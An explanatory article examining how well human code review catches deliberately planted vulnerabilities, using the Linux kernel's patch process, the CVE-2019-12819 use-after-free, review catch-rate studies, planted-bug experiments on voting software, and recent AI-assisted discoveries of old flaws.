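# Can human code review catch deliberately hidden vulnerabilities? Evidence from the Linux kernel and similar projects

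## How a patch enters the Linux kernel and what a reviewer sees

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to software before the project accepts it. Most large projects use it to catch mistakes. Open-source projects, which publish their code and take changes from strangers, also depend on it to guard against sabotage. A saboteur would want to plant a hidden vulnerability, a security flaw that its author adds on purpose and disguises as correct code or an honest mistake.

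Much of the evidence on whether experienced reviewers notice deliberately hidden flaws comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone. The kernel controls memory and hardware for every program on a machine, so a flaw in it can defeat those programs' protections. Anyone with an email address may propose a change to the kernel.

### From email to release

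Developers propose changes to source code as patches. A reviewer sees the lines added and removed, a few unchanged lines around them for context, and a message in which the author explains the patch's purpose. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes the stages that follow. A small patch from 2019 illustrates them, because the dates of its progress are still on record.

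On 21 February 2019, Yue Haibing proposed a correction to code that manages network hardware (Yue 2019, *mdio_bus*). Yue emailed it from an address at the Chinese company Huawei to four developers and copied two public mailing lists, one for the whole kernel and one for networking. Anyone on the lists may then reply with objections, and the author answers them or sends a new version.

Next, a maintainer decides whether to accept the patch. A maintainer is a person with authority to accept patches into a project or one part of it. Kernel developers divide the code into subsystems such as networking, memory management and video, and most subsystems have a maintainer who keeps a separate copy of the source, called a tree. A maintainer who accepts a patch adds it to that tree. Some trees also collect patches from smaller ones. For example, the networking tree takes patches from separate trees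 for wireless and for device drivers.

Patches move from the subsystem trees into linux-next, an integration tree that approximates the next kernel, where testers can try all the pending changes together before any of them becomes official. Each development cycle then starts with a merge window of about two weeks, when the top-level maintainers ask Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, to pull their collected patches into his own tree, which is the official kernel, or mainline. Developers spend the next six to ten weeks fixing problems, with a test version about once a week, and then Torvalds publishes the finished release.

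Fixes do not have to wait for a merge window. The openSUSE distribution's copy of Yue's patch is labelled as having entered the mainline in 5.0-rc8, the eighth test version of Linux 5.0. The full release came out on 3 March, ten days after the email.

Many users run older kernels, so a separate stable team supplies fixes for them. *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, says a patch must already be in the mainline, must be "obviously correct and tested", and may not exceed 100 lines with context. It must also fix a real bug or add the identifier of a new device. On 13 March Sasha Levin proposed Yue's patch for the 4.19 series, as patch 46 of 48. Companies that package Linux then add patches to their own versions, so a bad patch that passes review can reach both the stable kernels and those versions. An engineer at Canonical,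 the company behind Ubuntu, was still circulating Yue's fix on 5 July.

Torvalds cannot read everything he merges. The Linux kernel documentation's figure dates from the 2.6.38 release in 2011, when he personally picked 112 of more than 9,500 patches, a little over 1 percent. He sometimes looks closely at what a maintainer sends him, but he usually trusts the maintainers, who in turn trust the people running the trees below theirs. Kernel developers call this a "chain of trust". As a result, the later stages add far more testing and integration than new reading of the code.

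The volume has grown a great deal since then, most steeply in 2026. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in the February release, excluding entries that only join two trees. In *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers on the same basis for Linux 7.3, which came out on 18 October. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* confirms that both numbers are records. The release also had a record 807 first-time contributors. Newcomers made up about 16 percent of the developers in February and 27 percent in October, so maintainers now judge far more work from people with no track record in the project.

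The next release looks larger still. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* reports 19,671 commits (recorded changes) in that window, up from 16,267 in the previous one. These counts seem to include the bookkeeping entries, so they cannot be compared directly with the totals above. Phoronix attributes much of the growth to AI tools, which produce bug reports and fixes, and describes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

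### What the tags certify

Each patch collects short signed lines at the end of its message. According to the submission guide in the Linux kernel documentation, a person who adds a Signed-off-by line certifies that they wrote the patch or otherwise have the right to pass it on under the project's licence. The author adds one, and so does each maintainer who handles the patch on its way into the kernel. A maintainer who signs has normally looked at the code too, but the signature does not certify that.

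Reviewed-by is the stronger tag. Reviewers who offer it state that they have reviewed the patch on technical grounds, have raised their concerns with the author, and know of no remaining issue that should keep the patch out. They do not guarantee that the code works. In *docs*, a patch to the guide itself, Kozlowski (2026) quotes the guide's description of the tag as "a statement of opinion" and argues that only a person can give an opinion. According to the Linux kernel documentation's change log, this clarification went in on 25 May 2026, a few weeks after a separate addition on disclosing AI assistance.

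In a mailing list reply about that change, quoted in Brown (2026), Vlastimil Babka pointed out that review is "not just about absence of bugs". A reviewer also has to decide whether the kernel should have the change at all, and whether the approach suits the code around it. Searching for a disguised attack would be additional work, and neither tag indicates that anyone has done it.

Reviewing is also scarcer than patch writing. *netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) ranks participants in the networking subsystem by a "review score", roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted, to reward reading other people's code. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most maintainers have day jobs, and the main mailing list can carry 500 messages a day, which nobody follows in full. No kernel-wide rule requires a Reviewed-by tag. A small fix may therefore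 get close attention only from the maintainer who accepts it and perhaps a developer who knows the file. The fact that thousands of people could have read it on the list is weak evidence that many did.

### A five-year bug in one added line

Yue's patch removed a single line that had been in the kernel for about five years. The line's author had added it as a fix.

The fault it caused is a use-after-free, a memory error in which a program uses memory it has already released, or "freed". A program that needs working space asks for a block of memory and frees it when finished so that other code can use it. If the program then uses the block again, the block may hold other data. The program may crash, or it may read or overwrite data that belongs to another task, and an attacker who can influence what is stored in the block can sometimes use the error to take over the machine. Wu and Lu, in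 *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, break the error into three conditions: a free, a use, and the use coming after the free. These conditions can arise in different parts of a program, in code that different people wrote years apart.

In this case the memory held a description of a "bus", a link through which the kernel controls network chips. One function, `__mdiobus_register()`, announces a new bus to the rest of the kernel, and the announcement can fail. The kernel keeps a count of how many parts of the code still need such an object. Calling `put_device()` lowers the count by one, and at zero the kernel frees the memory. The usual practice after a failed registration is to make that call, because otherwise the count never reaches zero and the memory stays occupied for good. The function did not make the call, and somebody noticed. Abridged,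 with a plus sign marking the new line, the repair looked like this:

```
  if (err) {
+     put_device(&bus->dev);
      return -EINVAL;
  }
```

A reviewer who checks this line against the usual practice will approve it, but it causes a bug in code that the patch does not touch. When registration fails, the function reports the failure to the driver (the code for a particular piece of hardware) that called it. Most of these drivers then clean up by calling `mdiobus_free()`, which releases the bus. This worked correctly before the patch. After the patch, `put_device()` had already caused the kernel to free the bus, so `mdiobus_free()` used memory that had already been freed.

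The existing code already used the memory, and the patch added a line that freed it first. To see the problem, a reviewer would have had to look beyond the patch, find the drivers that call the function, and check what each does on failure. A developer who knew those drivers well might have done this from memory, but nothing in the changed lines suggested a need to. Registration also rarely fails, so ordinary use of the kernel was unlikely to expose the mistake.

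KASAN, a tool that checks a running kernel for memory errors, found the fault, according to Yue's message with the fix. The fix removed the line and left the job to `mdiobus_free()`. The flaw was listed as CVE-2019-12819 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *CVE-2019-12819 Detail*, the entry in the United States' National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the consequence as denial of service, meaning that an attacker could make the system stop working. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-12819* (2019), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it medium, at 5.5 out of 10. The flaw is instructive because of its latent period, the time between the merging of a flaw and its fix, which Wu and Lu put at five years even though anyone could read the line.

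### Accidental flaws, hidden flaws and deniability

Wu and Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota who also sent flawed test patches to kernel maintainers, treat CVE-2019-12819 as an accident, and nothing in its history suggests otherwise. But if a saboteur had sent the same line with the same message, reviewers would have seen the same patch. A saboteur whose flaw is spotted can therefore call it a mistake, and no one can disprove that from the code alone.

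Because a deliberate flaw can pass for an honest mistake, a reviewer can catch it without exposing the person who planted it. Reviewers normally point out an error, and the contributor thanks them, sends a corrected version and remains in good standing. Maintainers could treat errors with more suspicion, but treating just 1 percent of the changes in Linux 7.3 as possible attacks would mean investigating nearly 190 patches in one release, almost all from people who had done nothing wrong.

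Past bugs offer limited evidence about hidden vulnerabilities, because a project's history records what changed and who sent it, but not whether a flaw was deliberate. Wu and Lu collected 138 catalogued kernel vulnerabilities introduced by patches that each changed fewer than 30 lines, and assumed that all were unintentional. That is very probably right for nearly all of them. To measure how often reviewers catch hidden vulnerabilities, a researcher needs cases where the intent is known, either because someone ran an experiment or because an attacker was exposed.

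Records of accidental bugs remain a useful starting point, but a saboteur, unlike a developer who makes an honest mistake, can choose what to submit and when. An accidental bug may go unused for its whole latent period because nobody knows about it, whereas a saboteur knows about a planted flaw from the first day and can use it throughout. However, Wu and Lu assume that an outside attacker can submit only small changes that fix minor problems, since maintainers would not accept large new features from a stranger. The attacker also benefits only if the flaw is one they can exploit later. On balance, reviewers probably catch a smaller share of deliberate flaws than of honest mistakes.

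### What "reliably" has to mean

The natural measure of review is the catch rate, the share of faulty patches that review stops before they are merged. A hypothetical reviewer with a catch rate of *p* = 0.6 would miss four in ten faulty patches.

A second reader helps considerably, if the two work independently. A faulty patch gets through only when both miss it, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch

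1 − 0.4² = 0.84, or 84 percent.

Repeated attempts push the other way. Take an attacker who sends three faulty patches, each to a single reviewer, and pays nothing for being caught. The reviewer has to stop all three, and the chance of that is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. The attacker gets at least one past with probability

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, or 78 percent.

This reviewer therefore stops most bad patches but not most persistent attackers. Putting two independent reviewers on every patch cuts the attacker's chance of success to 1 − 0.84³, or about 41 percent. Getting it below 5 percent would take five independent reviewers, far more than a small kernel fix is likely to get. A catch rate of 84 percent might be very good for ordinary quality control, but it is a weak defence against someone who needs to succeed only once.

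Both calculations rest on assumptions that can fail. The first is that reviewers miss different things. Two people who read the same few lines, know the same conventions and skip the same distant files will tend to overlook the same flaws. Any number of such readers might have missed the line behind CVE-2019-12819. Suppose the second reviewer catches only a quarter of what the first one missed. The pair then stops 70 percent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) instead of 84 percent. If the second reviewer misses everything the first one missed, the figure stays at 60 percent. A second reviewer who knows the neighbouring code therefore helps more than one who knows only the same part as the first.

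The other assumption, that a failed attempt has no consequences, favours the attacker and may be unrealistic. If maintainers shut out the sender after the first catch, the attacker succeeds only when the first patch gets through, and the chance of success falls from 78 percent to 40. Maintainers are unlikely to be so strict, because the attacker can plausibly claim that the flaw was a mistake. If they recognise hostility in half of the patches they catch and forgive the rest as errors, the attacker's chance over three tries is about 56 percent. Even a ban may not last, since, as Wu and Lu observe, open-source communities tend not to check who a contributor is, and a banned person can return under another name.

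## How often review misses accidental bugs

Wu and Lu estimated how often reviewers miss accidental use-after-free bugs in the Linux kernel, using cases from January 2015 to August 2020. Their estimate can serve as a baseline for judging how well reviewers detect sabotage.

### A catch rate for one kind of kernel bug

They assembled two sets of bugs. One contained bugs that maintainers noticed during review and kept out of the kernel. The other contained bugs that got through review into a kernel branch and came to light later. The estimate is then a simple fraction:

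catch rate = caught / (caught + merged)

The baseline catch rate was 56.6 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for bugs that involved concurrency. In concurrent code, two tasks run at overlapping times, and a fault may appear only when their steps fall in a particular order. Three other complicating features had catch rates between 36 and 42 percent, and the flaw behind CVE-2019-12819 had two of them. Reviewers caught five of the nine bugs in the last category. For the other categories, the published table gives percentages without the counts needed to calculate margins of error.

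The rates describe the review process as a whole, in which maintainers mostly read patches but sometimes also run simple analysis tools. The 56.6 percent baseline may also overstate how often review catches use-after-free bugs. In a related comparison of latent periods, Wu and Lu excluded bugs found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. They did this to make the baseline resemble ordinary review. If the 56.6 percent figure excludes the same bugs, it leaves out some that reviewers missed, and the rate for all use-after-free bugs would be lower.

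### Why 56.6 percent may not be a ceiling

Wu and Lu call their rates upper bounds. The merged set includes only bugs that somebody has since found, so each new discovery adds to the denominator and lowers the rate. If half of the merged bugs were still unknown in August 2020, the true baseline would be about 39 percent.

This reasoning assumes that the caught set is complete, which is doubtful. A merged bug eventually leads to a fix, which often names the patch that caused the problem, but a bug stopped in review leaves at most an email. The reviewer may point at the faulty line without naming the type of error, or may ask for a different approach for unrelated reasons, which removes the bug before anyone notices it. A colleague may also catch the bug before the author posts the patch. If the count omits half of the caught bugs but none of the merged ones, the true rate is 72 percent.

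The published figure is too high only if the merged set is less complete than the caught set. If both are missing the same share, the errors cancel out. It is safer to treat 56.6 percent as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Incomplete data is less likely to explain the gap for concurrency bugs, since doubling the number caught would raise their rate only to about 32 percent.

### What separated good reviews from bad ones

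Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops, requires reviewers to approve every change. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) is a case-control study based on the project's records. It compares reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one, and looks back for differences between them.

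To find the first group, the researchers searched 404,878 review requests from March 2011 to March 2019 for comments containing any of 105 security-related keywords. They discarded the obviously irrelevant comments, inspected 1,337 by hand, and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had raised a real flaw and the author had acknowledged or corrected it. For the second group, they took 239 security bugs that developers had later fixed and traced them to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

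Dividing 516 by the total of 890 gives 58 percent, but this does not confirm the Linux figure. The researchers collected the two groups by different methods, so the ratio depends mostly on how well each search worked, and they do not present it as a catch rate. The design is better suited to showing how the two groups differed.

Paul and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the reviews. Given one random review that caught a bug and one that missed a bug, the model would rank the successful one higher about 91 percent of the time. Nine factors were significant predictors. The strongest was the number of directories (folders of source code) a change touched, and reviewers did worse as that number rose.

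Reviewers did much better when the change was a bug fix. Their odds of catching a defect (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) were 4.55 times as high as for other changes. If a defect in another kind of change had a 50 percent chance of being caught, a similar defect in a bug fix would have an 82 percent chance. Reviewers also did better on files they had often reviewed before, on more complex files, in longer reviews, and when they and the change's author had a history of reviewing together. They did worse on files with many earlier changes and in reviews with many comments.

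Reviewers who had done more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch a defect. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or haste but have no definite explanation. These reviewers may also have received harder changes. The result for review time is similarly hard to interpret, because finding a defect prolongs a review while the author prepares a correction.

The number of reviewers had no detectable effect, although a second independent reader should help considerably. Reviewers of the same change may tend to overlook the same things, or any benefit may be hidden because projects assign more reviewers to difficult changes.

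The type of defect mattered a great deal too:

| Type of defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
| Poor access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers usually catch defects visible in a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, but tend to miss those that require running the code or following it over a longer distance. Use-after-free is in the last row of the table, and the history of CVE-2019-12819 fits their conclusion well.

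The row for race conditions (concurrency faults in which the result depends on which task runs first) seems to contradict the Linux data, because Chromium OS reviewers apparently caught most of them. Part of the difference may come from the keyword search. The list includes "race" and "racy" but not use-after-free, although "dangling", a word for a reference to released memory, would have found some of those comments. The search would have missed a reviewer's comment that an object "is already gone here". The researchers argue that such omissions do not affect the study, but the omissions do affect comparisons between defect types if the search works better for some types than for others. Races are also hard to find after release, so the count of ten misses is probably too low. Wu and Lu also measured only use-after-free bugs that involved concurrency, whereas the Chromium OS row covers all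 races.

### Do more readers help?

Open-source developers have a well-known argument for expecting review to work, which the programmer Eric Raymond called Linus's law, after Torvalds, in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond also put it at greater length, writing that with a large base of testers and developers, the fix for almost any problem will be obvious to someone. That depends on somebody noticing the problem first. A security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, so until then users have nothing to report.

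An opposing view is that too many contributors get in each other's way. Meneely and Williams (2009) tested both ideas on the kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial version of Linux, by comparing its change logs with its known vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were more likely to contain a vulnerability than files with fewer contributors. Files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were also more likely to contain one. This second result is closer to what Raymond would predict, since those groups were not pooling what they knew.

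The pattern held beyond the kernel. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, added the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Across the three projects, files changed by six or more developers were more likely to be vulnerable. Vulnerable files were still rare. Of the 10,454 kernel files that developers changed over a 16-month period, 284, or about 3 percent, later needed a security fix.

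These studies counted the people who changed a file, who did not necessarily review it. Heavily edited files also tend to do more complicated work, and a file with many developers may attract more security researchers, who then find more of its flaws. Meneely labelled files with no known vulnerabilities "neutral" instead of safe because they could contain undiscovered ones.

A 2014 study by Meneely and seven colleagues came closer to testing review itself. Its abstract, in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list, describes 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in the Chromium browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously reviewed security fixes.

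Maintainers probably call in more reviewers when code looks risky, so this finding doesn't show that extra reviewers cause vulnerabilities. But together with the Chromium OS result, it gives little support for relying on the number of reviewers alone. Reviewers' relevant experience looks more useful.

### How long the missed bugs survive

Bugs that pass review can be found later through reading, testing or ordinary use. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured how long this takes in Linux. She collected 125,183 records in which a fix has a "Fixes:" tag naming the change that introduced the bug, and compared the date of the fix with the date of that change.

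The bugs had a mean lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7, but 13.5 percent survived for at least five years and 4.2 percent for at least ten. Use-after-free bugs lasted 3.2 years on average and race conditions 5.1, the longest of any type she reports. The long lifetime of race conditions is consistent with the low catch rate for concurrency bugs in Linux.

Like CVE-2019-12819, one of the oldest bugs came from a fix. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock (tasks waiting for each other forever) in netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. The fix made the kernel miscount how many parts of the code still needed an object, so it sometimes never released the object's memory. Nobody fixed this leak until August 2025. The developer who did needed about 20 minutes of repeated testing to reproduce it.

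All these lifetimes come from bugs that somebody has found, which biases the averages. Suppose ten bugs enter the kernel in the same week. Developers find seven of them after an average of six months, and the other three are still there after four years. The average lifetime of all ten is already at least 1.55 years, and it grows for as long as the three stay hidden. Statisticians call this right-censoring, because the unfinished lifetimes extend past the end of the data.

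The choice of sample can also raise the average. When Qu looked only at fixes made in 2025, the mean bug lifetime rose to 2.8 years because that year's fixes included a backlog of very old bugs. The average lifetime will rise when people search old code harder, even if reviewers have not become any worse.

She tries to avoid the censoring problem by measuring the share of bugs that developers found within a year. It rises from 0 percent for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69 percent for those from 2022, which she calls real progress. Some of it probably is, since kernel testing tools have improved a lot. But the zero is hard to believe, because it would mean that nobody fixed any bug from 2010 within a year. More likely, developers seldom used the tag then, so the quick fixes are missing from the data. The sample has only 1,033 bugs from 2010, compared with 11,090 from 2022. Even over the whole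 period, only about 28 percent of the commits that mention a fix carry the tag.

Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a follow-up on the same data, identifies 117 "super-reviewers" whose fixes came after 1.1 years on average, sooner than those of developers overall. Part of the difference comes from the definition, which required at least 100 fixes and an average bug lifetime at least 20 percent below the overall average. These people may also work on newer code or in areas with better testing. The term is a little misleading because it is based on bugs they fixed after the merge and doesn't measure how many they stopped before it.

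### Old bugs that AI systems found

Since late 2025, AI systems have found flaws in widely used code that had passed review long before. Red Hat reports that a system from the security company AISLE found several in OpenSSL, which many programs use for encryption, and in the download tool curl. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reported a much older flaw, in the Linux kernel, in April 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had found it using the company's programming tool Claude Code. He also found several other kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, and said he had never found one of that kind before.

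A few days later, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a larger search with a newer Anthropic model. They gave the model a project's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and let it run experiments. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many video services use. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

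The three old flaws suggest that reviewers missed them for different reasons. The one in OpenBSD depended on two mistakes. The first was usually harmless by itself, and the second seemed impossible to reach because triggering it required very large numbers to wrap around to negative ones. A reviewer could have understood either piece of code and still approved it. In FFmpeg, the underlying mistake dated from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code around it. A reviewer in 2010 would have needed to recognise an assumption made seven years earlier.

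The failure to catch the FreeBSD bug is harder to excuse. The code copied incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory, and its length check allowed more data than the block could hold. Chromium OS reviewers caught most mistakes of this general kind. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such files because they assume someone has already checked them. Old code in a popular project may therefore have had few careful readers since its first review, even if many people have used it.

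These discoveries show that reviewers missed some serious flaws, but a catch rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many similar flaws reviewers stopped over the same decades. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* refers to the announcement's "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Outsiders also could not see most of the evidence at the time, because over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and the researchers withheld the details. Human experts had checked 198 of the reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them, but Anthropic had hired those experts and was assessing its own product.

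Even so, the discoveries affect how to interpret the earlier measurements. Wu and Lu were right that many merged bugs were still unknown, and any use-after-free from their period found since then lowers their catch rate. Qu gathered her data in January 2026, before the April reports. If developers are now fixing many old flaws, the average lifetime in the next such study will probably be longer.

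### From honest mistakes to disguised ones

The baseline catch rate of 56.6 percent is probably too high for hidden flaws, because an attacker can choose what to submit. Even at that rate, the attacker from the earlier calculation, with three attempts and no penalty for failure, gets at least one flaw past review 82 percent of the time. At the 19.4 percent catch rate for concurrency flaws, the figure is over 99 percent, though few real attackers could choose what to submit so freely.

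Honest authors also help reviewers find their mistakes. A reviewer who is unsure whether an object is still in use will often ask, and an honest author will check and admit the problem, while a saboteur can reply with a confident, false explanation. In 30 percent of Qu's cases, the person who introduced the bug also fixed it after the merge, but a saboteur would leave the flaw in place. Shared history between author and reviewer was associated with better detection in Chromium OS, and someone new to the project lacks that history.

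Other differences favour the reviewer. An outsider who can submit only small fixes has to hide a bug in changes that are relatively easy to read. Chromium OS reviewers did better when a change touched few directories, and much better when it was a bug fix. According to another abstract in RIT's list, Meneely and five colleagues found in 2013 that changes which introduced vulnerabilities into the Apache web server were on average more than twice as large as other changes. A typical accidental vulnerability therefore has more code around it than one hidden in an outsider's small fix would. The researchers also found that a change was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability when its author was new to that code, which gives maintainers a reason to read a newcomer's patch closely even if they don't suspect malice.

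Reviewers can also stop a hidden flaw without noticing it, by rejecting a patch as unnecessary or asking for a simpler one. The data rarely include such cases, so the measured rate could understate how many hostile patches fail. But a small patch helps reviewers only if the flaw is visible in the lines they are reviewing, which was not the case for CVE-2019-12819.

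## Experiments in which reviewers searched for planted bugs

A project's records leave out every flaw that nobody has found yet. When researchers plant the flaws themselves, they know how many there are and can count how many each reviewer finds. These experiments are somewhat unrealistic, because the code has to be short enough for people to finish reviewing, and the reviewers often know that something is wrong with it.

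### Experts who knew where to look

In 2007 Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, asked security experts to review Pvote, a 460-line program for voting machines that Yee had designed to be easy to check. The experts found no bugs, which could mean either that the program had none or that they had missed them. Yee and Wagner therefore planted three bugs, which they ranked as easy, medium and hard to find, and asked the reviewers to search again.

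The search was far easier than a normal review. All three bugs were in one 100-line region, and the reviewers knew which region it was. Wagner later offered the public a version of the exercise, reproduced in *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), and listed the other help the original reviewers had received. They had an account of the program's design principles and an "assurance document", a detailed argument for why the program was secure. They could also ask Yee and Wagner questions while reviewing.

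One reviewer found two of the bugs in about 70 minutes. The others found only the easy one. Nobody found the hard one, although the reviewers spent a combined total of about 20 hours searching.

Twenty hours for 100 lines is 12 minutes per line. If each of the 18,765 changes in Linux 7.3 had just ten lines to check, reviewing them all at that pace would take about 37,500 hours. That would occupy 94 people full time for a ten-week development cycle, and they could still miss a bug like the hard one.

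The result is weak evidence of how often experts miss bugs in general, because finding two bugs out of three is statistically compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 9 and 99 percent. Yee and Wagner also judged for themselves how difficult the bugs were. The experiment does show that several experts can know a short passage contains a deliberate flaw, study it for hours and still not see it.

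Yee and Wagner were particularly interested in attacks by insiders, so they warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer truthfully when the reviewers could have checked the answer mechanically or in an independent source, such as questions about the programming language or what the code did when it ran. They could mislead the reviewers about anything else.

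Even with this warning, reviewers said it was hard to distrust an author they were talking to, and they also mentioned fatigue. Both problems are likely to be worse for kernel maintainers, who have more patches to read and usually no reason to suspect the sender. Most contributors who answer questions promptly and politely are trustworthy, and doing so normally makes a contributor seem more trustworthy.

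Ordinary testing would not have caught the bug either. Before an election, officials often cast trial ballots with at least one vote for each candidate and check that the machine counts them correctly. According to *The Ka-Ping challenge*, Yee and Wagner deliberately chose a bug that this test would miss. The flaw behind CVE-2019-12819 was also unlikely to show up in ordinary use.

### When a second team helps

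Students in a graduate computer security course at Rice University planted flaws in Hack-a-Vote, a simplified voting program of about 2,000 lines, as an assignment. The organisers published the results in 2004. Each pair of students first played dishonest developers paid to rig an election, and spent two weeks adding flaws to the program. Some changes altered votes, while others let a person vote twice, revealed how people had voted, or shut a machine down.

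Each pair then had a week to audit the altered programs of two other pairs. The students already knew the original program, but they could not compare it directly with the altered versions, because that would have shown them every changed line.

Two pairs audited each program. Both pairs found about two-thirds of the planted flaws, and just one of the two found each of the others, except for a way to disable the voting system, which both missed. On average, a pair therefore caught a little over 80 percent of the flaws. Some pairs noticed the suspicious code but misunderstood what it did. In a kernel review this might still be enough, because a maintainer can refuse code that looks wrong without working out how an attacker would use it.

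The second pair of students helped a great deal, but the additional experts in the Pvote review found nothing the best reviewer had missed. The number of reviewers also had no detectable effect in Chromium OS.

Differences in difficulty could explain much of this. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all flaws, and every flaw is equally difficult. Two reviewers working independently then catch

1 − 0.5² = 0.75, or 75 percent.

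Now suppose instead that half the flaws are easy, with a catch rate of 90 percent, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 10 percent. One reviewer still catches half of them on average. Two reviewers catch 99 percent of the easy flaws and 19 percent of the hard ones, which makes

(0.99 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.59, or 59 percent.

With five reviewers, the figures are 97 percent for the equally difficult flaws and 70 percent for the mixed ones. The reviewers are equally independent in both cases, but in the mixed case nearly all the flaws left after two or three reviews are hard to find. The bugs planted in Pvote were deliberately chosen to vary in difficulty.

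The students also approached the code differently, with some pairs beginning with the largest file and others going straight to code that seemed out of place. If everyone had started from the same file and run out of time at the same point, they would probably have missed more of the same flaws. A maintainer could ask a second reviewer to start in a different place from the first, such as the code that calls the changed function.

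These students had some advantages over professional auditors, since the code was clean and well commented and the rules forbade drastic changes to it. But they were fitting the audits around other work. The biggest difference is probably the size of the code. A commercial voting system of the time had more than 50,000 lines, and an employee of a company that had reviewed it estimated a 99.9 percent chance that malicious code hidden in it would go unnoticed. That estimate was an opinion, and no experiment supports such an exact number.

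### Experience and false alarms

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application contained seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

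Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been quicker to call something a vulnerability, which would raise both counts even if they understood the code no better than the others. If so, a project could catch a larger share of vulnerabilities by asking reviewers to be more suspicious, but it would also get more false alarms.

The burden of false alarms depends heavily on how rare sabotage is. If one in every thousand of the 18,765 changes in Linux 7.3 were hostile, which is almost certainly too high an estimate, there would be about 19 hostile changes. A reviewer who flagged 80 percent of hostile changes and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones would raise about 15 correct alarms and 937 false ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would be real. After investigating a few dozen honest contributors, maintainers might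 reasonably start to ignore the warnings. Asking only for a correction is less of a burden, but it lets a saboteur pass the flaw off as a mistake.

Later work suggests that the kind of experience matters. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues found that people who reviewed code more often were more likely to notice a vulnerability, as were people who said they actively considered security when writing code. Years of professional experience made no significant difference, but the statistical model included more than 20 characteristics of only 146 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the Chromium OS records, experience with the files in a change was useful. Neither of these experiments could measure that because the code was unfamiliar to the participants.

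### Reviewers who were not looking for vulnerabilities

The experts in the Pvote review and the students at Rice knew they were looking for deliberate flaws. Someone reviewing an ordinary patch thinks about whether it works and whether the project needs it. To see what reviewers notice in that frame of mind, Braz and colleagues told their participants only that the study was about improving code review.

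Of the 146 participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience in software development. Each saw a Java change of about 140 lines that let employees buy extra holiday. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two versions. In the first, the code was open to SQL injection because it inserted an employee's identification number directly into a database command. In the second, the code did not check the number of days requested, so an employee who asked for a negative number would receive money instead of paying it.

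Both flaws came from failing to check input, and everything needed to spot them was in the changed lines. SQL injection is a textbook example. The negative-number flaw is just as simple, but fewer developers have seen that kind of attack.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning | 13 | 7 |
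| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The researchers had also added an ordinary bug, which caused a wrong result in an unusual case. Of the 66 reviewers whose code contained the unchecked quantity, 37 found this bug and 14 found the vulnerability, so most were reading with some care. Reviewers who found the ordinary bug were no more likely than the rest to find the vulnerability. A maintainer who is good at catching ordinary bugs may therefore be worse at catching security flaws than colleagues assume.

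After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let those who had missed it look again. Twenty more found it, but 60 still did not. Several of those whose code contained the unchecked quantity mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Others admitted that they had not paid enough attention, had concentrated on something else or did not know enough about security.

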